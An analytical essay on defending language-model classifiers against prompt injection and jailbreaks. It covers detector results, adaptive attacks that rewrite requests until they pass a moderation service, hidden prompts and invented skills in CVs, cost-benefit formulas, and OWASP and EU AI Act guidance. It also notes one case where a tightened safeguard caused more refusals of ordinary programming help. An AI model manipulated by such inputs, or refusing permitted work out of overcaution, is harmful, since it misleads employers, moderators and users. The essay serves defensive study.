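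*CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) proposes detecting prompt injection with three model calls instead of one. One model argues that a text is an attack, another argues that it is harmless, and a third decides. With Google's Gemma 3 12B, this reduced false alarms on harmless texts containing suspicious words from 42% to 26% compared with asking a single model directly, but the share of planted attacks detected also fell, from 96% to 74%. With a Llama model, false alarms fell from 9% to 5% and detection fell from 60% to 15%. Only Microsoft's small Phi-4 model detected more attacks (26% instead of 17%) without more false alarms. Wu and Maslowski conclude that the single model is the better detector overall.

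### Rules for what happens after the answer

The software needs a fixed rule for replies that aren't valid labels. A sensible rule for the comment filter is to query the model once more and, if the reply is still invalid, send the comment to a moderator, never publish it automatically. This takes up moderators' time. A defence can also produce invalid replies, as the warning that made o4-mini refuse to answer did. In hiring, the rule must not count an invalid reply as a rejection, or the defence would reject honest applicants.

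Having people review every input is too expensive, so developers often reserve human review for uncertain cases. The newspaper could have a moderator read every comment that scores between 0.3 and 0.7. This helps with comments whose classification a small change could flip. It fails when an attack leaves the model confident. Imitated examples may do this by giving the model a plainly harmless text to judge. An attacker can also plant an instruction to report full confidence, as in the tests by Yao and colleagues.

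A moderator should therefore also read a random sample of the comments that passed. Suppose an attack has cut the newspaper's recall from 90% to 60%. Of the 895 comments that now pass, 40 break the rules, and a random sample of 50 has about a 90% chance of containing at least one of them. The newspaper will probably learn about the attack the same day, although the sample won't stop it.

Human review is also worthwhile when an error would be serious, such as before the newspaper permanently bans a commenter. Alternatively, the developer can make sure that no label triggers anything drastic. REMOVE can hide a comment instead of deleting it, and ALLOW can show a new user's comment to a few readers first. An employer can use a classifier to rank CVs for recruiters without rejecting any. An applicant who tricks the classifier then moves up the pile but doesn't eliminate a competitor, unless the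 recruiters read only the first twenty CVs and in effect reject the rest.

### How to test a defence

A test of a defence has to include harmless texts, and some of these should resemble attacks, such as an honest comment that quotes abuse, a CV with white decorative text, or a long comment that changes the subject. How much false alarms matter depends on how rare violations are. If π is the share of texts that are violations, R the recall and F the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

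πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

With R = 96% and F = 6%, as for Llama Guard above, 94% of flags are correct when half of the texts are violations. Only 14% of flags are correct when 1% of the texts are violations, as with hidden text in CVs.

Comparing two systems fairly also requires giving them the same false alarm rate. The tester adjusts each system's threshold until both wrongly flag, say, 5% of ordinary harmless texts, then compares how many attacks they catch. Without this step, the tester can't tell whether a defence makes the classifier better at separating attacks from harmless texts or just shifts it towards one kind of error. Wu and Maslowski did not match the rates, so their three-model design may do little more than raise the threshold for calling a text an attack.

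A defence also needs to be compared with no defence at all. In *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) count separately how many attacks pass a safety classifier and how many produce a harmful answer. When Llama Guard checked requests to a Llama 3 model, 70% of the attacks passed it but only 22.7% produced a harmful answer. Without Llama Guard, the model gave harmful answers to 23.7% of the attacks, so nearly all the protection came from the model's own refusals. The researchers also propose measuring the delay a defence adds and the extra memory it uses.

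The hardest test is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Xin and colleagues took a method that keeps rewriting a request until a judge model rates the chatbot's answer as fully harmful. It succeeded 97.6% of the time without OpenAI's moderation service and 28.4% of the time with it. When they changed only the stopping rule, so that the method continued until the answer also passed the moderation service, it succeeded 88.3% of the time. Such filters do make jailbreaking take more effort, as Xin and colleagues infer, but the average attack needed only 3.4 rounds instead of 2.0.

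Liu and colleagues tested ten earlier defences for AI agents, as well as their own, against fixed attacks and attacks that a program optimised against each defence. The table shows some results on the standard set of tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The figures for their own detector are for the version without adversarial training.

| Defence | What it does | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not attacked |
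|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 59.6% | 52.5% | 65.8% |
| PIGuard | Detects planted commands | 0.0% | 26.7% | 44.5% |
| DataFilter | Removes planted commands | 12.8% | 33.8% | 64.2% |
| Liu and colleagues' detector | Removes planted commands | 0.0% | 8.0% | 57.6% |
| Progent | Restricts what the agent may do | 7.9% | 7.8% | 62.0% |
| DRIFT | Restricts actions and isolates planted text | 2.5% | 6.1% | 49.1% |

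Published defences have often lost much of their effect in tests like these, particularly those that try to detect attacks by their wording. PIGuard, which had stopped every attack, let through more than a quarter. Progent and DRIFT lost less of their effect, probably because rephrasing a command doesn't give the agent permission to carry it out. But restrictions can also reduce how many tasks the agent completes. On a harder set of tasks, it completed 46.7% with no defence, 18.3% with DRIFT and 6.7% with Progent. A classifier needs far less freedom than an agent, so limiting what its labels can trigger should interfere less with its work.

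The undefended agent did slightly better against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. Optimising an attack with a program does not necessarily make it stronger, so testers should try several kinds of attack and report the most successful one for each defence.

Neither He and colleagues nor Akdemir and Levy tried adaptive attacks on their defences, so their results apply only until attackers adjust. How quickly attackers can adjust depends on how much feedback they get. A chatbot user sees at once whether a request went through and can try again within seconds. A commenter finds out when the comment appears or doesn't. A job applicant may wait weeks for a rejection that gives no reason, and can learn very little about the classifier from it. A realistic test would give the attacker as many attempts, and as much information after each one, as the system's real users get.

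## Whether systematic safeguards are justified

A safeguard is systematic, or routine, if developers install it in every classifier that reads outsiders' text, without waiting for signs that anyone is attacking that particular system. The argument for working this way has five premises:

1. Someone gains from a wrong label.
2. Attempts to get one are common, or will become common.
3. The attempts succeed against current models.
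4. Later checks don't catch the wrong labels.
5. The safeguards prevent more loss than they cause.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 each supply a factor in the expected loss from attacks:

loss = N × a × d × (1 − q) × L

Here N is the number of texts, a is the share that carry an attack, d is the share of attacks that change the verdict, q is the chance that someone corrects a wrong verdict before it does harm, and L is the loss from one uncorrected mistake. Because the factors multiply, one very small factor can make the total loss negligible even when the others are large.

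### Who gains from a wrong label

A spammer gains when a filter fails. Job applicants seem to gain too, though some recruiters deny it. Rumage (2025), in *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms*, quotes the recruiting consultant Mike Peditto, who thinks very few companies just send a CV to ChatGPT and ask whether the candidate is good. Even if software recommends someone, a recruiter still reads the CV and can say no. Most applicant-tracking systems rank candidates but leave rejections to a person.

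This is a good argument against expecting a hidden prompt to win a job, but a weaker one against expecting it to win an interview. A recruiter with 400 applications may never reach the 300th, so a higher rank is worth having even if it guarantees nothing. And an applicant who wrongly believes the trick works has the same motive to try it as one who is right.

### Whether enough people try

Roughly 1% of CVs contain hidden text meant to influence software, and the share has fallen since 2024. Supporters of routine safeguards answer that low counts can be misleading. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranked prompt injection first in its August 2026 list for language-model applications, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it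 would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone.

According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vote among practitioners determined three quarters of the ranking's weight. The other quarter came from 7,714 incidents in public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. OWASP attributes the mismatch between the vote and the incident data to a "defense effect", meaning that security teams work so hard against injection that few successful attacks reach a public database.

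That may be true, but the count would look the same if injection did little damage. Comparing organisations that have defences with similar ones that don't would help to separate the two explanations. The vote is also an unreliable guide to frequency, since the same practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, while it ranked near the top in the incident data. For classifiers, the database is weak evidence either way, because an employer who interviews the wrong person because of a doctored CV is unlikely to notice or report it.

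Attempts are also easy, which is another reason to expect more of them. Kevin Kim, an employment lawyer, argues in Mintz's *The Risks of AI Prompt Injections in the Workplace* that anyone who can write a sentence can try one. But that has been true for as long as language models have read CVs, and about 99% of applicants still don't appear to hide anything. Something other than a lack of skill must be stopping most of them, such as honesty, ignorance of the trick, doubt that it works or fear of discovery. Attempts could rise quickly if doubt is the main thing stopping them and a reliable method becomes public.

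### Whether attempts succeed

Waiting for better models may not make safeguards unnecessary. Crude commands already fail against many good models, but a classifier that reads millions of texts often runs on a small, cheap model, and in several of the tests above such models were the easiest to manipulate. Even a model that ignored every planted command could still be misled by a false claim in the text.

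*ResumeShield* (2026), a paper on protecting CV screening, says that fabricated qualifications can work more reliably than commands because many systems sort a CV into fields such as skills and education before scoring it. A command fits none of these fields and may be dropped, while an invented skill goes into the skills field. The paper attributes this finding to the large CV study by Zhang and colleagues, but they offered it only as a possible explanation for what applicants do and never measured which method works better. If the explanation is right, training models to resist commands will do little about the most common kind of manipulation in CVs.

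In rankings, a trick stops helping its users once most applicants adopt it, as the experiment with ten CVs showed. A trick that gets spam past a comment filter can keep working however many spammers use it, because one spammer's success doesn't reduce another's chances.

### Whether anyone notices afterwards

If Peditto is right that recruiters usually see hidden text and reject applicants who use it, q is high in hiring, at least for hidden text.

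Rumage repeats the story of a graduate who got one interview from about 60 applications, then six from 30 after adding a hidden prompt. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about once in 200 such comparisons. But the prompt went viral, so probably far more than 200 people tried it, and newspapers hear from those who got good results by chance.

How much a later check helps depends on which texts it covers. Recruiters read the CVs that the software recommends, so they may spot a wrong acceptance, but they don't see the better candidate it displaced. Moderators usually read only the comments that a filter has flagged, so they miss a comment that fools the filter unless a reader reports it. If a request gets past a safety classifier, the model behind it may still refuse, and a second classifier may stop the answer.

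### A worked comparison

The last premise requires numbers. Those below are illustrative, but two come from tests described above. The drop in recall is the largest Cloudflare found for any of its models, and the false alarms correspond to an accuracy loss that He and colleagues measured for one defence.

Suppose a large newspaper receives 1,000,000 comments a month, of which 20,000 break its rules. The filter normally has a recall of 90%, so it misses 2,000 of them. Now 5% of the violating comments, or 1,000, carry an attack that lowers recall to 67%. The attacks add

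1,000 × (0.90 − 0.67) = 230 misses

A defence stops every one of these attacks but wrongly flags an additional 2.4% of all comments, which makes 24,000 false alarms. It is worth having only if

230 × (cost of a miss) > 24,000 × (cost of a false alarm)

so a miss must cost more than about 104 times as much as a false alarm. In working time, if a moderator needs 30 seconds to check and restore each comment, the defence takes 200 hours a month, or 52 minutes for every miss it prevents. A newspaper might well pay that to stop a death threat, but hardly to stop somebody calling Martin a halfwit.

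If every violator attacks, the added misses with the same defence rise to 4,600 and the ratio falls to about 5. Preventing each miss then takes less than three minutes of a moderator's time, which most newspapers would accept for ordinary abuse.

Suppose instead that the software removes invisible characters and hidden markup before the filter reads a comment. This stops only half of the successful attacks, or 115, but it adds just 100 false alarms because it rarely damages an honest comment. It is therefore worthwhile even if a miss does slightly less harm than a false alarm. If cleaning each comment costs a hundredth of a cent, the price of the cheaper CV detector, a month of comments would cost $100, or 87 cents for each miss prevented.

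| Defence | Violators who attack | Misses prevented | False alarms added | A miss must cost at least this many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly defence on all comments | 5% | 230 | 24,000 | 104 |
| Costly defence on all comments | 100% | 4,600 | 24,000 | 5 |
| Cleaning only | 5% | 115 | 100 | 0.9 |
| Costly defence added after cleaning | 5% | 115 | 24,000 | 209 |
| Costly defence on new accounts only | 5% | 115 | 1,200 | 10 |

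Once cleaning has removed the easy half of the attacks, the defence that causes false alarms is twice as hard to justify, because it has fewer misses left to prevent but causes just as many false alarms. A developer who compares each defence only with having no defence would overlook this and might install both.

The row for new accounts is based on the assumption that they write 50,000 of the comments and half of the attacks. Using the defence only on new accounts gives up half of its benefit but avoids 95% of its false alarms. The remaining false alarms would all fall on new readers, which may put them off commenting.

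The example favours the costly defence by assuming that it stops every attack that would otherwise succeed. If attackers adapt so that it stops only half of them, the first ratio doubles to 209.

Attacks also account for only a small share of the violating comments this newspaper misses. It misses 2,000 for ordinary reasons, nearly nine times as many as the attacks add. If clearer rules or a better model raised recall from 90% to 92% on the 19,000 unaltered violations, the newspaper would catch 380 more, which is more than it would gain by stopping every attack.

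Whether safeguards are justified also depends on whose losses should count. A newspaper pays for its moderators' hours but doesn't bear the distress of a person insulted in a comment. An employer loses very little by interviewing the second-best candidate, but the best candidate may lose a job. A business that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to adopt too little protection, or protection that shifts the burden to honest users through false alarms. This tendency is one of the better arguments for legal duties.

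### What security bodies recommend

OWASP and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both advise developers to treat any text from outside as something that might manipulate the model. Their main advice is to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage, which doesn't require installing every available defence. In the announcement of OWASP's new list (OWASP, 2026), its founder Steve Wilson calls for "enforceable controls" around what AI systems can access, decide and do. In passages of the list that Invicti quotes, OWASP tells developers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and to design the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled.

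Much of this advice is about agents, which can send emails or delete files. A classifier can only return a label, so a developer applying the advice has to limit what the label triggers. David C relays a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An applicant has no authority to invite herself to an interview, so under this rule a model that has read her CV shouldn't have it either. A commenter who fools a filter, however, gains only the ability to publish, which everyone has on an unmoderated site. The rule therefore forbids automatic hiring decisions but can allow automatic publication, which seems about right for ordinary comments, though not for threats.

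Both bodies also accept that some risk will remain. David C warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether, and against filters that look for known phrases, since attackers can reword those phrases endlessly. He thinks a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. OWASP's *0. AI Security Overview* points out that removing an unnecessary AI component removes all of its AI-related risks. For example, an employer who needs to know only whether applicants speak Spanish can ask them on a form, where they could still lie but would have no model to manipulate.

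In its overview, OWASP advises organisations to work out which threats apply to each of their uses of AI and choose controls accordingly. OWASP's *2. Input threats* warns that overly aggressive responses to suspected attacks may disrupt legitimate use. So the security bodies support routinely assuming that text may be hostile and routinely limiting the consequences, but they leave organisations to decide whether the risk justifies more expensive defences.

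### Legal duties and advice to employers

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against inputs designed to make a model err. Euronews (2025) lists analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications among the high-risk uses. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include spam filters or newspaper comment filters.

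These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including recruitment (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products as a safety component. The delay should allow time for technical standards and supporting infrastructure (Loyens & Loeff, *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*).

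Article 15 covers accuracy as well as resistance to attack, so adding more defences doesn't necessarily improve compliance. A warning in the prompt could make a model more resistant to attack but less accurate if it led the model to treat honest applicants as suspicious. According to OWASP's overview, the Act also requires documentation of the risk assessment, the choice of controls and the reasons for that choice. A company that decides against a defence should therefore be able to show how it reached that decision, which is hard without having measured false alarms.

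Lawyers in the United States already give employers similar advice. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections*, published after a Brazilian court fined two lawyers for planting a hidden command, recommends checking documents for hidden text, asking vendors how they detect it, testing screening tools regularly and keeping records. It calls meaningful human review the most important safeguard, partly because review also helps against bias. This is a good reason to prefer human review to a specialised detector, since the employer gets some benefit even if no applicant ever attempts an attack. But human review is also the most expensive of these measures, and it does little good if a recruiter only glances at the software's top ten candidates.

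Mintz's advice concerns legal risk as well as bad hires. Records matter if a rejected applicant sues, whether or not anyone manipulated the ranking. Legal risk can therefore justify testing and documentation even when attacks are too rare to justify them otherwise. It can also be a reason not to use a detector that wrongly accuses people.

### Deterrence instead of defence

If recruiters reject cheats and courts punish them, employers and courts may be able to rely on fear of discovery instead of adding safeguards to the classifier. The falling share of CVs with hidden text may show that this fear deters people, but the share would also fall if people had noticed that the trick didn't work, or had switched to methods that the detector misses.

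A simple model shows whom penalties are likely to deter. Someone who weighs only the costs and benefits will attack if

s × G > p × P

where s is the chance of success, G the gain, p the chance of discovery and P the penalty. A lawyer who plants a command in a court filing risks a fine and a professional reputation, so P is large and even a small p may be enough. An applicant who expects a rejection anyway loses almost nothing if the employer rejects her for cheating. Penalties will therefore have the least effect on weak candidates, who are the ones with most to gain from a false list of skills. A spammer with a disposable account has nothing to lose either.

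OWASP's page on input threats recommends requiring users to identify themselves, because linking actions to people deters misuse and makes it easier to trace. This requirement suits a company's internal system or a paid service better than a public comment section, where many people have good reasons to stay anonymous.

Deterrence also depends on detection, since the probability of being caught, p, is zero if nobody looks. The deterrence argument specifically supports safeguards that find some cheats and almost never accuse an honest person. The two CV detectors used together come close to this. No such detector exists for visible but misleading text, and it is less clear that the writer deserves a penalty.

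### Scaling safeguards with risk

A developer can base a classifier's level of protection on how much an input's author gains from a particular label, how much harm a miss would do, and how likely someone is to catch the miss later. In the formula for expected loss, the first affects a, the second is L and the third is q. A small internal tool and a national hiring system would then get different defences even if they used the same model and nearly the same prompt.

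Developers have to guess these quantities in advance and may often guess too low. An organisation with fifty small classifiers may also find it easier to protect them all than to study each one. These are good reasons to clean the text, send garbled replies to a person and limit what a label can trigger by default wherever outsiders write the text, since these measures take little effort. They are much weaker reasons to use a defence that flags one more honest comment in every 42, because applying it everywhere can easily do more harm than the attacks would.

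The level of protection should depend on what the classifier is used for and how people behave in that setting, not on who they are. In Zhang and colleagues' candidate-matching data, the rate of hidden text ranged from 0.56% among people with doctorates to 1.40% among those with 15 to 20 years' experience. Entry-level and executive candidates had above-average rates, perhaps because they face more competition or higher stakes. These differences are too small to help an employer much. An employer who checked only the group with the highest rate would still have to check about 70 CVs to find one case, and would miss most of the others. The researchers warn against using the figures to prejudge applicants.

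#### Texts whose authors don't care about the label

An archive that sorts old papers into letters and memos needs ordinary quality checks but hardly any defence against attack. One exception is that text planted for other AI systems may disrupt a classifier, even though the text's author has nothing to gain from the label. For example, a new scientific paper being sorted by topic may contain a command meant for AI reviewers, and a web page may contain a notice telling AI systems to output nonsense. Removing hidden text is enough protection in these cases, and it rarely makes topic classification worse.

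The developer also has to notice if the label is put to a new use. For example, a company that sorted customers' messages only for statistics might start using the labels to decide who gets a refund first. OWASP's overview advises testing again after any change to a model, prompt, policy or threshold. Developers should also test again after a change in what the label triggers.

#### Texts from people who want a particular label

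Job applicants have a strong motive to manipulate a model that screens CVs. A missed attempt does moderate harm to the employer but can do serious harm to another applicant. Comparing the visible page with the extracted text takes little effort and catches hidden text, the most common trick, so it is worth doing routinely, as long as a person looks at the file before accusing anyone. Automatically rejecting applicants on the model's score alone is hard to defend, because no later check would catch a wrongful rejection.

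A comment filter needs text cleaning, a daily sample of published comments, and an easy way for readers to report abuse. The defence in the worked example, which hides some polite comments for an hour, is not worth using routinely against insults at a 5% attack rate. The newspaper could still use it against threats, if it can separate them from insults, because a missed threat may well be more than 100 times as bad as a polite comment hidden for an hour. The newspaper should also test the defence and keep it ready in case the daily sample shows that attacks are increasing.

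#### Requests to a guarded AI model

Systematic defences for a safety classifier can be justified even if serious attempts are extremely rare. Suppose a defence adds 500 refusals per million exchanges and prevents one dangerous answer in every ten million. It then adds 5,000 refusals for each dangerous answer it prevents. That is a small harm if the answer would have given real help with a biological weapon, but an absurd one if it would have pointed out a software flaw that any free scanner finds. The same classifier may receive both kinds of request, so its developer should set the strength of the defence separately for each area. With Anthropic's Fable 5, public pressure set the strength instead, and closing an almost harmless gap led to more refusals for ordinary programmers.

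The model can still refuse a request that gets past the classifier, but this helps only to the extent that the two fail independently. If the wording that gets past the classifier also gets past the model, q is much lower than we would estimate from testing each separately.

### When low observed rates are a poor guide

Developers who scale safeguards with risk can estimate the risk of accidents tolerably well from past rates, but this works less well for attacks because attackers respond to defences. The observed rate of attacks depends partly on how well they currently work. In the worked example, 5% of violators attack under present conditions. If a reliable method spread among spammers, that share could approach 100% within weeks, and a newspaper that had just decided against the defence would have relied on last year's figure.

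How fast this happens depends on feedback. OWASP's page on input threats describes an attack that needs 10,000 tries. At one try a minute, it takes about a week, which gives the defender time to notice. Many attacks on chatbots and comment filters depend on repeated tries, so limiting them and hiding the confidence score are sensible precautions. These precautions don't stop an attacker who succeeds on the first try or who practises on a similar model until the text is ready.

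Low rates are a somewhat better guide in hiring, because job applicants get slow and uninformative feedback. Zhang and colleagues found no CVs containing strings of symbols optimised by a program, but they caution that such strings may still appear. An individual applicant has neither the skill nor enough attempts to find one. A company that sells CV-writing services could have both, particularly if many employers buy their screening software from the same vendor. It could test thousands of versions on its own copy of the software and sell the result to every customer. The rate would then jump even though no applicant had learned anything.

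For the most dangerous requests, the observed rate of jailbreaks matters less than the harm a single success would cause. A million harmless conversations provide very little evidence about whether someone who spends a month looking for a jailbreak will find one. Developers have to estimate that risk from tests by skilled attackers and from how much a successful attacker would gain.

Because of the defence effect that OWASP describes, a classifier with good defences will record few successful attacks, and its owner may conclude that the defences were never needed. But an owner could also justify a useless defence indefinitely by crediting it for the absence of attacks. One way to get better evidence is to run the classifier with and without the defence on the same incoming texts, act on only one set of labels, and have people read a sample of the cases where the two disagree. For the newspaper,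 a month of this would give a direct estimate of the false alarms and of the attacks that the defence currently stops. It would not reveal the attacks that both versions miss, or how many more people would attempt attacks if they learned that the defence had been removed.
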